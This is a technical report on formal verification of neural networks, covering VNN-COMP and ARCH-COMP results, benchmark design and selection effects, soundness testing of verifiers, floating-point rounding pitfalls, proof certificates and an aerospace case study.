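The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances and a maximum score of 2,400. The 2025 regular track had 16 benchmarks and a maximum score of 1,600. The table combines results from Ladner and colleagues for 2026 and Kaulen and colleagues for 2025.

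| Tool | Score 2026 | Instances solved 2026 | Score 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1566.9 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | – |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1228.4 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1430.2 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 796.4 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 987.2 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | – |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | – |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | – |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | – |
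| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 740.3 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 593.3 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | – |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances and had the top score, alone or shared, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. Vibecheck, a new verifier that its developers wrote with an AI coding tool, solved 92%. After these two there is a large gap to PyRAT, at 79%.

The gap between the top two tools depends heavily on a few instances. α,β-CROWN finished 65.4 points ahead of Vibecheck, and 38.9 of those points came from the traffic-sign benchmark, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. No tool proved any property there. The benchmark's networks are binarised, meaning most of their weights can only be 1 or −1, and most verifiers got no result on them.

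α,β-CROWN lost most of its missing points to ACT, which came tenth. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of the vision-transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and scored 61.5. The competition can't show whether ACT's other 77 proofs are right. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining ones may not expose an unsound verifier. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect result here needs an independent check.

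The extended track had six benchmarks with 245 instances. α,β-CROWN scored the maximum 600 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 574.0 and PyRAT with 478.0. One benchmark compares pairs of ACAS Xu networks, and α,β-CROWN solved all 50 of its instances, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. Another checks whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic. All 50 of its instances had counterexamples, so it measured how well tools find counterexamples, not how well they prove properties.

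### What the benchmarks cover

The regular track covers much more than images with altered pixels. One benchmark tests whether a network's predicted settings for a power grid stay within the limits of generators and transmission lines. In another, from the aerospace company Collins, a network estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part from sensor readings, and some properties require the estimate to move in the right direction when a reading changes. A third tests image classifiers on a robot whose camera moves slightly.

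The next table shows how many instances four of the tools solved on nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the network does | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | classifies sentences | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,047 | 823 |
| malbeware | classifies malware | 150 | 150 | 148 | 146 | 149 |
| CORA | classifies digits and photographs | 180 | 152 | 152 | 150 | 147 |
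| NN4Sys | predicts quantities for databases and video streaming | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 26 |
| ml4acopf | predicts power-grid settings | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 | 17 |
| LSNC-ReLU | keeps a small drone stable | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | classifies photographs | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 33 |
| Challenging Certified Training | classifies photographs | 60 | 38 | 33 | 16 | 11 |
| Traffic signs | classifies road signs | 45 | 36 | 22 | 1 | 0 |

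On 14 of the 24 benchmarks, at least one tool solved every instance. If we take the best tool on each benchmark, only 131 of the 3,373 instances remain unsolved, and 112 of those are in four benchmarks of image classifiers. So the hardest remaining problems are mostly robustness proofs for moderately large image networks, a task that verifiers have worked on from the beginning.

### How much of the test is easy

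Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered SuperSimple to find out how far basic methods go. This verifier makes only one attempt at a proof. It solved 1,551 instances (46%) without a GPU and finished ahead of three research tools that can split a problem into cases.

More than half of these instances (823) came from safeNLP, whose network has a single hidden layer of 128 units. Without safeNLP, SuperSimple's share falls from 46% to 32%. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Most violations in the competition are therefore easy to find with a standard attack, and the strongest verifiers differ from a basic one mainly in what they can prove.

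Kaulen also wants SuperSimple to identify benchmarks that are too easy to be useful. Malbeware is one, since SuperSimple solved 149 of its 150 instances and eight other tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, solved fewer. The benchmark proposed by the CORA team is a less obvious case. SuperSimple came within five instances of the best tools there, but there were 28 instances that no tool solved. The time limit is only 30 seconds per instance, and a longer one might separate the tools better.

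### Making old instances harder

Easy benchmarks are difficult to replace because new ones are often too hard for every tool. Li and Nguyen describe both problems in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*. Their program, Relusplitter, makes an existing instance harder to verify by rewriting the network. It turns stable units, which are always on or always off in the region of interest, into unstable ones. The network still computes the same function, so the right answer stays the same.

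The small network from the first section can show how this is possible. Take only inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25. Both hidden units are then always on, so y = 2x1, and bound propagation proves at once that y is at most 2. Now use the fact that any number w equals ReLU(w) − ReLU(−w), and replace the first hidden unit by

h1 = 0.75 + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.75) − ReLU(0.75 − x1 − x2)

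The value of h1 is the same for every input in the region. But the sum x1 + x2 runs from 0.25 to 1.25, and both new units switch within that range. The linear bounds from the second section now give y ≤ 2.25 at best, whatever slope the tool chooses. Proving a claim such as "y is at most 2.1" now requires a case split, which it didn't before. Rewriting hundreds of units this way can make an easy instance slow to verify.

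The 2026 competition included 120 Relusplitter instances, both original and rewritten, based on ACAS Xu and three older image benchmarks. The rewritten instances had three times the usual time limit. SuperSimple solved 52 of the 120, PyRAT 94, and NeuralSAT and ACT 108 each. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes the top tools, though it still distinguishes those in the middle of the field. Rewriting also can't add new kinds of network or property.

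### Who sets the test

Teams that enter VNN-COMP also propose many of its benchmarks, vote on all of them, and help write the competition report. The 2026 report has nine authors, six of whom belong to teams that entered tools. Those teams account for seven of the 13 entries. The α,β-CROWN team has no member among the nine authors, but it proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, one of them with outside collaborators.

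The scores suggest that those seven benchmarks favoured the winner. α,β-CROWN averaged 92 on its own seven and 100 on the other 17, but its rivals' scores differed much more between the two groups. PyRAT averaged 54 on the seven and 84 on the rest, so α,β-CROWN's lead over PyRAT was more than twice as large on the seven. On the drone benchmark LSNC-ReLU, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved more than nine of the 80 instances.

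Vibecheck's results suggest that this isn't simple favouritism. Across the same seven benchmarks, it scored 646.1 points and α,β-CROWN scored 643.9. Vibecheck comes from a different university but uses some of the same techniques, so bound propagation with fast branching on a GPU seems to score well on these benchmarks, whoever implements it. Proposers probably think first of problems their methods can handle, and the competition then measures progress on those problems. Proposing a benchmark doesn't guarantee success on it, however, as CORA came only eighth on the one its own team proposed.

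Filtering is a subtler problem. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image whose robustness plain CROWN could already prove. This made the benchmarks harder, and SuperSimple, which relies on CROWN and α-CROWN, proved nothing on either. It also made CROWN the standard for which instances count as difficult. Images that are easy for CROWN but hard for a zonotope method were left out, so no tool gets credit for handling them.

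The Challenging Certified Training benchmark shows how much the selection of instances can change a verifier's success rate. Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, and 5% remained undecided. He then picked 60 instances for the benchmark, including 18 of the undecided ones. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 63% of these. The 95% it decided in the first run is a better guide to how often a verifier will succeed on ordinary images, though that figure also depends on the networks, which were specially trained to be easier to verify.

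Teams can also adjust their tools to each benchmark. NNV uses different methods for different benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate competition version, which it advises people to use only for reproducing the results. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. A company that runs a verifier on its own network will not have settings prepared by the developers, so it should expect weaker results than those reported in the competition.

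### Safeguards and comparison over time

The organisers limit these problems in several ways. They publish the benchmarks, results and scoring scripts, and they require teams to supply scripts that install and run their tools automatically. In 2025 teams had to fix their settings before the final test sets became public. The organisers also check counterexamples by running the network themselves. In 2026 they released the whole evaluation platform, so anyone with a suitable server can rehearse an entry or repeat a comparison.

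Progress from year to year is harder to measure, because both the benchmarks and the rivals change. α,β-CROWN scored 98% of the maximum in both 2025 and 2026, which means only that it stayed ahead. NeuralSAT fell from 89% of the maximum to 72%, although the two reports list the same version of its code. The drop must come from new benchmarks, stronger rivals and penalties. Because of penalties, NeuralSAT scored zero on safeNLP, where it gave 86 wrong answers and 963 correct ones. If it had left those 86 undecided, it would have overtaken PyRAT for third place by about one point. PyRAT, meanwhile, had moved from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU.

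The competition has become broader. It adopted ONNX and VNN-LIB in 2021. In 2022 it had 12 benchmarks, half of them about the robustness of image classifiers. It split into two tracks in 2024, and by 2026 it had 30 benchmarks across both.

For future years, Ladner and colleagues propose a fixed set of benchmarks for tracking progress, less tuning, a mode that gives a tool many instances at once, and stricter tests of soundness. They also want to judge results against known answers wherever these exist, and eventually to require a checkable proof with every "proved" result. The 2025 report already listed the same ideas, so the organisers seem to have had difficulty carrying them out.

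### The same tools with default settings

A ranking doesn't show whether the tools solve the same instances. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, a Leiden University thesis, König (2025) tested eight complete verifiers with default settings, as an ordinary user would. The study covered 79 networks trained on MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, with 100 images each. Every pixel could change by up to 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each verifier had an hour per image. The experiments took about 16 years of processor time and one year of GPU time.

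α,β-CROWN did not always win. The table shows the three verifiers that use a GPU, on ReLU networks without max-pooling. There were 2,500 instances for each data set. "Only this tool" counts the instances that neither of the other two could solve.

| Verifier | Solved, MNIST | Only this tool | Solved, CIFAR-10 | Only this tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 1,828 | 7 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 1,639 | 20 |
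| BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 2,332 | 250 |

On MNIST, α,β-CROWN solved the most instances, but at least one other verifier also solved each instance it solved. On CIFAR-10, BaDNB, an older branch-and-bound verifier, solved 504 more instances than α,β-CROWN. The verifiers that run on ordinary processors also complemented each other. On CIFAR-10, Neurify solved 915 instances and VeriNet solved 841. Running each for half an hour solved 963 in total, with no more computing time than either one used alone.

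König concludes that the leading verifiers complement one another and that none dominates, and finds the same pattern in the 2022 competition results. This supports using portfolios, as Auto-Verify does. But part of this complementarity comes from software limits rather than from the methods. Neurify, for example, failed on many MNIST networks because it could not read images stored in three dimensions. Of the CIFAR-10 instances that any GPU verifier solved, at most 102 were solved by proof. Most of BaDNB's lead must therefore consist of counterexamples, and running a good falsifier first might have removed much of it.

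The tools have also changed since König's tests. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved all but 209 of the regular instances, so the other tools together could have added at most 6%. A portfolio is probably most useful to people who run verifiers with default settings, or whose networks use features that some tools do not support.

### Networks that control machines

In VNN-COMP, tools check one pass through a network at a time. ARCH-COMP has a category for systems in which a network controls a machine repeatedly. The network reads the machine's state and sets a control, such as a force, which is held until the next reading while the machine moves according to the laws of physics. A tool has to bound every state the machine can reach. The organisers call the event a friendly competition and do not rank the entrants. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes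 results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same hardware.

These problems are hard because errors in the bounds compound from step to step. Suppose a machine's position x starts between −1 and 1, and at each step the network returns −0.5x, which is added to x. The true position halves every time. A tool that uses intervals computes that the network's output lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but doesn't keep track of how that output depends on x. It adds the two ranges and gets a next position between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, the computed range is 58 times as wide as at the start, while the true range has shrunk to a thousandth of its original width.

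Better tools track the link between state and output, but they still add a little error at each step. A wider range leaves more of the network's units unstable, which makes the next bound looser. If the range grows by 1% too much per step, it is 1.35 times too wide after 30 steps and about 145 times too wide after 500.

In one benchmark, a robot steers around an obstacle for six seconds and acts every 0.2 seconds, for a total of 30 steps. In another, CartPole, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart for ten seconds and acts every 0.02 seconds, for a total of 500 steps. All four tools verified at least one version of the robot's controller. Only CORA verified CartPole, and only for a starting region with 40% of the required width in each dimension. Sasaki and colleagues also suspect that the frequent control steps made CartPole hard to verify.

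Counting each controller and starting condition separately gives 23 instances:

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Unknown | No result listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 | 17 |

CORA's 14 proofs include one for the reduced version of CartPole. Because immrax assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of at intervals, its results are not directly comparable with those of the other tools. This assumption explains why it found a violation for a simple pendulum that the other three tools verified. For a benchmark about the rotation of a rigid body, the report's table lists immrax's result as a violation, but the text describes it as a proof.

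Running times varied widely between tools. For a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, CORA finished in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting region into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting region a hundredth as wide in each dimension. A spacecraft docking manoeuvre has simple dynamics, but no tool fully verified it because its speed limit is a nonlinear function of the distance to the target.

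Training a controller to be more robust can help verification as much as using a better verifier. The robot benchmark includes an ordinary controller and one trained on whole sets of states to make it more robust. CORA needed 412 seconds for the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one, and JuliaReach could verify only the robust one.

One benchmark tests whether an aircraft that follows a network's advice stays out of danger, a question that Katz and colleagues left open for ACAS Xu. It uses VerticalCAS, a related system that tells pilots to climb or descend. One aircraft starts about 130 feet above another, already descending towards it, and must not come within 100 feet vertically for the next ten seconds. The advice leaves the pilot some choice of acceleration. The full property covers every choice, but the tools checked a simpler version in which the pilot always takes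 the middle option or always takes the worst one.

CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft was safe at an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, whether the pilot chose the middle option or the worst one. At 22.5 feet per second, the middle option was still safe, but the worst led to a violation. At 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, both options led to violations. Checking the network's scores alone could not have found these limits, because they depend on how far the aircraft moves between one piece of advice and the next.

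The controllers in ARCH-COMP are tiny compared with the networks in VNN-COMP. None has more than a thousand units or five hidden layers, and none takes more than 12 inputs. Progress has also been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers five tools on the same 12 benchmarks. One of them, NNV, did not return in 2026, and the other four reached almost the same verdicts as the year before. JuliaReach cut one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14, but the extra speed did not settle the open cases. These systems also have no equivalent of VNN-LIB, so each team still has to read the physical model and the property from separate files and connect them by hand.

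## Testing the verifiers themselves

Verifiers usually return a verdict of "proved" without any evidence that a user can check. VNN-COMP counts such a verdict as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof goes unnoticed if nobody finds the violation.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that no entrant in the 2023 competition found a counterexample in the vision-transformer benchmark, and that Marabou reported a proof for every instance. Those proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used. A better test uses properties for which the tester already knows the right answer.

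### Logical formulas as networks

SAT ReLU, a benchmark by Edoardo Manino, consists of 100 random logical formulas rewritten as networks. Half of the formulas have a solution and half do not. The translation resembles the one in the proof of NP-completeness. Take the formula "(A or B) and (not A or not B)", which is true when exactly one of A and B is true. A network that fits the description by Ladner and colleagues has two inputs between 0 and 1 and one hidden unit for each clause:

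h1 = ReLU(1 − A − B)
h2 = ReLU(A + B − 1)
y1 = 1 − h1 − h2

If A and B are 0 or 1, then h1 = 1 only when both are false and h2 = 1 only when both are true. So y1 is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. But A = B = 0.5 also gives y1 = 1, so a second output has to exclude fractions:

y2 = 1 − ReLU(A − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − A) − ReLU(B − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − B)

The output y2 is 0 when each input is 0 or 1, and positive otherwise. The query is whether any input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. The input (1, 0) does, so the correct verdict is "violated". Adding the clauses "A or not B" and "not A or B" leaves the formula with no solution, so the correct verdict becomes "proved".

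In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright got all 100 answers right. PyRAT solved 89 and left the other 11 unsolved. SuperSimple solved 65 but gave 14 wrong answers, all on formulas that have a solution.

Ladner and colleagues do not give the cause of SuperSimple's errors, but rounding may explain them. In the encoding above, the smallest possible value of y2 is exactly 0, and linear bounds find this limit. If a rounding error turns the computed limit into 0.0000001, a tool that bounds each output separately will report that y2 is always positive and that no counterexample exists. This result is correct by chance if the formula has no solution, and a false proof if it has one. SuperSimple's 31 correct proofs are also suspicious, because exact bounds on y1 and y2 separately could not have proved anything here.

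### Counterexamples that attacks miss

Most verifiers first attack the network and start a proof only if the attack fails. A test of the proof method therefore needs violations that attacks do not find. Zhou and colleagues train networks to contain them:

1. They draw random inputs with random labels. For half of the inputs, they choose a counterexample at random near the edge of the permitted region and give it the wrong label.
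2. They train the network to give each planted counterexample its wrong label, but only by a small margin, because a large margin makes the counterexample easier to find.
3. At the same time, they keep attacking the network and train it to label the attacked inputs correctly. They reuse the attacks from the last 300 rounds, because a correction for one attack often undoes an earlier one.
4. After training, they run much stronger attacks, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and discard every instance where an attack succeeds.

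The benchmark contains 206 counterexamples hidden in 26 small networks. Zhou and colleagues measured two of these networks. In one, the planted inputs were on average 0.00026 away from a correctly labelled input, while the permitted change was 0.5. In the other, the average distance was 0.00073 and the permitted change was 0.2. Each violation therefore occupies a very small part of the permitted region. The benchmark also includes ordinary instances, so developers cannot assume that every property fails.

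Any proof of a property with a planted counterexample is false. The table gives the number of false proofs and lists the two versions of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT separately.

| Verifier | Average pooling (20 planted) | Tanh (18) | Vision transformer (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | 10 | 0 | 0 |
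| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | not supported |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | not supported |

No verifier gave a false proof on the other types of network.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both used the library auto_LiRPA, which handled average pooling incorrectly. A pooling layer slides a window over an image and averages the values inside it. The library assumed that each step of the window was as long as the window itself, and it gave wrong bounds without any warning when this was not so. Its developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases. Comparing the two verifiers with each other could easily have missed it, since they shared the faulty code. Marabou's developers suspected the connection to Gurobi's quadratic solver, but the cause remains unknown.

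Finding no false proofs is only weak evidence that a verifier is sound, because a verifier that runs out of time on every instance would also give none. On the networks with a single convolutional layer, PyRAT proved 25% of the ordinary instances and the 2023 version of Marabou proved 7.5%, so these tools had few opportunities to give a false proof.

The 2026 competition used a new version of the benchmark, with 60 properties of two networks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 of them and Vibecheck to 39, so the strongest tools now find most violations of this kind. CORA found no counterexamples to those 45 properties, but it did not report proofs of them either. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers, all on properties that other tools had shown to be false. ACT did not enter this benchmark, although its 77 unconfirmed proofs about vision transformers are the results that most need such a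 test.

### Wrong answers in 2026

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in the regular track. The competition counts missing or invalid counterexamples as wrong answers, along with wrong verdicts.

| Tool | Wrong answers | Share of its answers | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 79% | safeNLP (661) and 16 others |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 3.4% | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
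| nnenum | 58 | 4.0% | safeNLP (54), malbeware (2), ACAS Xu (1), cersyve (1) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 0.9% | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 0.6% | distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | 0.4% | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | 0.06% | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 0.03% | SoundnessBench |

The AI-written Vibecheck gave no wrong answers, and neither did PyRAT, NNV, Bright or n2v.

Agate's total is weak evidence about its proofs. Shortly before the deadline, its developer, David Shriver, introduced a bug in the code that writes counterexamples, and the organisers accepted none of them. Shriver has since fixed the bug, which probably explains most of the 955 cases, but not all. At least 14 concern properties that α,β-CROWN proved, so if those proofs are right, both Agate's verdict and its counterexample file were wrong.

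α,β-CROWN's one error was almost certainly a rejected counterexample. No tool settled that property, so nothing could have refuted a proof. SobolBox probably made the opposite mistake. It had two wrong answers on the cGAN benchmark, and the numbers fit two false "proved" verdicts on properties that α,β-CROWN had shown to be violated. SobolBox also earned points for a "proved" verdict on a cGAN property that α,β-CROWN left open.

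For NeuralSAT and nnenum, Ladner and colleagues do not separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples. At least 58 of NeuralSAT's 86 wrong answers on safeNLP concern properties that are violated. In each of these cases, NeuralSAT either reported that the property holds or found a violation but returned an invalid counterexample. A false proof is much worse for a user, because an invalid counterexample is easy to detect. ACT gave its ten wrong answers despite its built-in check for unsoundness.

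### Rounding

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of exact real numbers. Computers typically run it with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, and round after every operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, illustrate the difference with SoftSign, an activation function:

s(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

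In exact arithmetic, raising x never lowers s(x). But a C program that computes this formula gives

s(15) = 0.9375
s(15.00000286) = 0.93749994

The drop comes from the denominator. Adding 1 to the second input gives 16.00000286, which lies halfway between two numbers the format can store. The computer rounds it up to 16.00000381, and dividing by this larger number makes the result too small.

Errors of this size rarely matter by themselves, but a network can amplify them. Consider a network with one input x between 0.5 and 1:

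y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

In exact arithmetic y = x, so a verifier can correctly prove that y is at least 0.5. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. Adding x to 16,777,216 therefore changes nothing, and the program returns y = 0 for every input in the range. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, but an attacker could choose them deliberately.

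The order of operations also matters, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. Programs use several convolution algorithms, each with its own order of operations, so a network may behave slightly differently on new hardware or with a new library. Manino and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which such differences were large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that network verifiers produce. A safety margin in the property helps only if it exceeds the total rounding error, so choosing the margin requires a bound on that error.

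### Verifying the code instead

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. Software verifiers already check ordinary C code and follow the computer's rounding rules. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs. The programs range from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and each contains a property with a known answer. For small functions, the researchers found the answer by testing every possible input, which is feasible because a 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values. They constructed other programs, including 96 networks built from logical formulas like those in SAT ReLU, so that the answer was known in advance.

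On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Some of the difficulty seemed to come from mathematical functions such as tanh, because the C language leaves their exact results up to each library. Manino and colleagues therefore supplied explicit code for these functions, but the results hardly improved.

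An earlier version of the benchmark seems to have helped, since most tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024. But when Manino and colleagues ran versions of one tool, ESBMC, going back to 2018, some newer versions did worse than older ones. For now, users have to choose between verifiers that handle large networks but mostly ignore rounding, and verifiers that model rounding but handle only small pieces of a network.

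### Which counterexamples count

Rounding also makes some counterexamples hard to judge. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the organisers of VNN-COMP take only the input from a tool's counterexample file and recompute the outputs with ONNX Runtime.

Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking the result against the property. In the small network from the first section, y never exceeds 2, so the claim that y stays below 2.00005 is true. But the input (1, 0) gives y = 2, only 0.00005 below the limit. With a tolerance of 0.0001, this input would count as a counterexample, even though a tool that proved the claim would also be right.

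The 2026 rules distinguish three cases:

- If the input lies exactly within the permitted region and the computed output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is correct. It earns full points and refutes any proof of the same property.
- If the input lies exactly within the region but the output misses by at most 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points. It does not refute another tool's proof.
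- Any other counterexample is wrong and incurs the penalty.

In the example, the tool that returned (1, 0) and the tool that proved the claim would both earn points, even though their answers contradict each other. The rule prevents the correct proof from losing points. An input of (1.00001, 0) would be wrong because x1 may not exceed 1.

Some cases close to the limit remain unsettled because ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output is not the network's exact value. The organisers fixed the software versions and ran ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor, which makes each decision repeatable, but a different version or machine might lead to a different decision. A verifier could also incur the penalty for a mathematically correct proof. One that reasons about real numbers would prove that SoftSign never decreases, but if ONNX Runtime computes SoftSign as the C program does, the inputs 15 and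 15.00000286 would form an exact counterexample.

### Shrinking a failing case

After a test exposes a wrong answer from a verifier, developers still have to find the bug, which is difficult when the failing case involves a network with thousands of units. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) automates part of this work with delta debugging, which keeps simplifying a failing case as long as it still fails.

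DelBugV starts with a network, a property and two verifiers that disagree about it. At least one of the two must have returned a counterexample, and running the network on it shows which verifier is wrong. The other verifier then serves as the reference. DelBugV repeats three steps:

1. Make the network smaller in a way that keeps its output on the counterexample the same or similar.
2. Run both verifiers on the smaller network.
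3. Keep the change if they still disagree, or if the faulty verifier returns an invalid counterexample. Otherwise undo it and try another.

DelBugV can shrink a network by removing the ReLUs from a layer. It replaces each unit that is on at the counterexample with the sum the unit computes before its ReLU, replaces each unit that is off with zero, and then merges the layer with the next one. In the small network, both units are on at the input (1, 0.5), so this step reduces the network to y = 2x1. The new network gives the same output as the old one at (1, 0.5), but differs from it elsewhere.

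Elsaleh and Katz applied DelBugV to four verifiers that had given conflicting or wrong answers in the 2021 competition: Marabou, NNV, nnenum and NeuralVerification.jl. DelBugV shrank the failing networks by 96.8% on average. If a verifier returns invalid counterexamples, DelBugV can work without a reference, because running the network on them is enough to expose the error.

A change could fix the faulty verifier's answer but trigger a different bug in the reference verifier. Elsaleh and Katz consider this unlikely because each change is local, and they suggest using several reference verifiers to reduce the risk further. DelBugV needs a known failure to start from, so it complements benchmarks such as SoundnessBench but cannot replace them.

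### Proofs that another program can check

Tests can expose a bug in a verifier, but they cannot show that a particular verdict is right. The verifier has to produce a certificate that a separate checker can confirm, as Marabou does for some networks.

For ReLU networks, such a certificate contains a list of cases and a set of multipliers for each case. Multiplying the known inequalities by these numbers and adding the results produces a contradiction, which rules out a counterexample in that case. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

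Here is a certificate for the claim that y is at most 2.5 in the small network. It uses the same three cases as the earlier proof.

| Case | Output in this case | Inequalities, with multipliers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | y = h2 | 1 × (h2 ≤ 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 + 1), 0.5 × (x1 ≤ 1), 0.5 × (−x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | y = x1 + x2 | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1), 1 × (x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
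| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | y = 2x1 | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |

A counterexample would need y above 2.5, so each result rules one out. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that each inequality follows from the network or the case, that no multiplier is negative, and that the sums are correct. The first row also uses the upper line of a ReLU, which is valid only if x1 − x2 stays between −2 and 2. The certificate must justify this range in the same way, and in a deeper network it must include a separate justification for every hidden unit with such a line.

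The checker does not have to choose splits or search for multipliers, so it can be short and simple. If it computes with exact fractions, small errors in the multipliers have little effect. If the verifier wrote 1.9999 instead of 2 in the last row, 0.0001 × x1 would be left over. The checker could bound this term by 0.0001 and still prove y ≤ 2.

The size of a certificate and the time needed to check it both grow with the number of cases, although checking each case takes only multiplication and addition. As a rough estimate, a network with 300 ReLUs might need 1,000 multipliers per case, or 8 kilobytes at 8 bytes each. A proof with 100,000 cases would then take up 800 megabytes. Many multipliers are zero in practice and need no storage, but a proof with millions of cases could still produce a very large file.

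A certificate does not remove every source of error. The checker must derive the inequalities from the network file itself, because if it copied them from the verifier, a mistake like the one in auto_LiRPA would go unnoticed. The checker also assumes exact arithmetic, so the network containing 16,777,216 would get a valid certificate that y is at least 0.5, even though the program returns 0 because of rounding.

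Zhou and colleagues point out that each proof-production method works only with a particular verifier, so it cannot test the many tools that give no proofs. The range of tools is growing, and NeuralSAT's developers, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, published *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* in 2026. Elboher and colleagues' method is for verifiers that first simplify the network, so its certificate must also show that the simplified network covers everything the original can do.

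## Use on real systems

A company that wants to verify its own network has no ready-made benchmark. Its engineers have to turn requirements into properties, adapt the network to a form the verifier accepts, pay for the computing, and persuade a regulator that the results count as evidence.

### The remaining life of a bearing

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, trained three networks to estimate how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Each network takes a series of recent sensor measurements and returns one number, the remaining useful life. A reliable estimate would let airlines service a part when needed rather than at fixed intervals.

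The usual evidence for aviation software does not transfer well to such a network. Developers normally run tests that exercise all the code, and they trace it back to written requirements. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a set of slides from Collins, Cofer (2023) points out that tests reach 100% coverage of a network too easily, and that no weight or line of code corresponds to a particular requirement. A network could pass both checks and still have learned unintended behaviour.

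Collins wrote three kinds of property for its networks, which have 400 to 800 inputs and at most 262,000 parameters. Ladner and colleagues give the ranges used in the competition:

| Property | What it requires | Changes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | the estimate changes little when a few readings change | 2 to 16 readings, by 5% to 40% |
| Monotonicity | the estimate moves in the right direction when readings shift | shifts of 5% to 20% |
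| If-then | readings within given ranges lead to an estimate within a given range | ranges of several widths |

Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, checked robustness and monotonicity around points from the test data, though they would have liked to prove both properties for all possible inputs. They combined abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes bound propagation, with simulations to search for counterexamples. They left open how well the local properties approximate the global ones.

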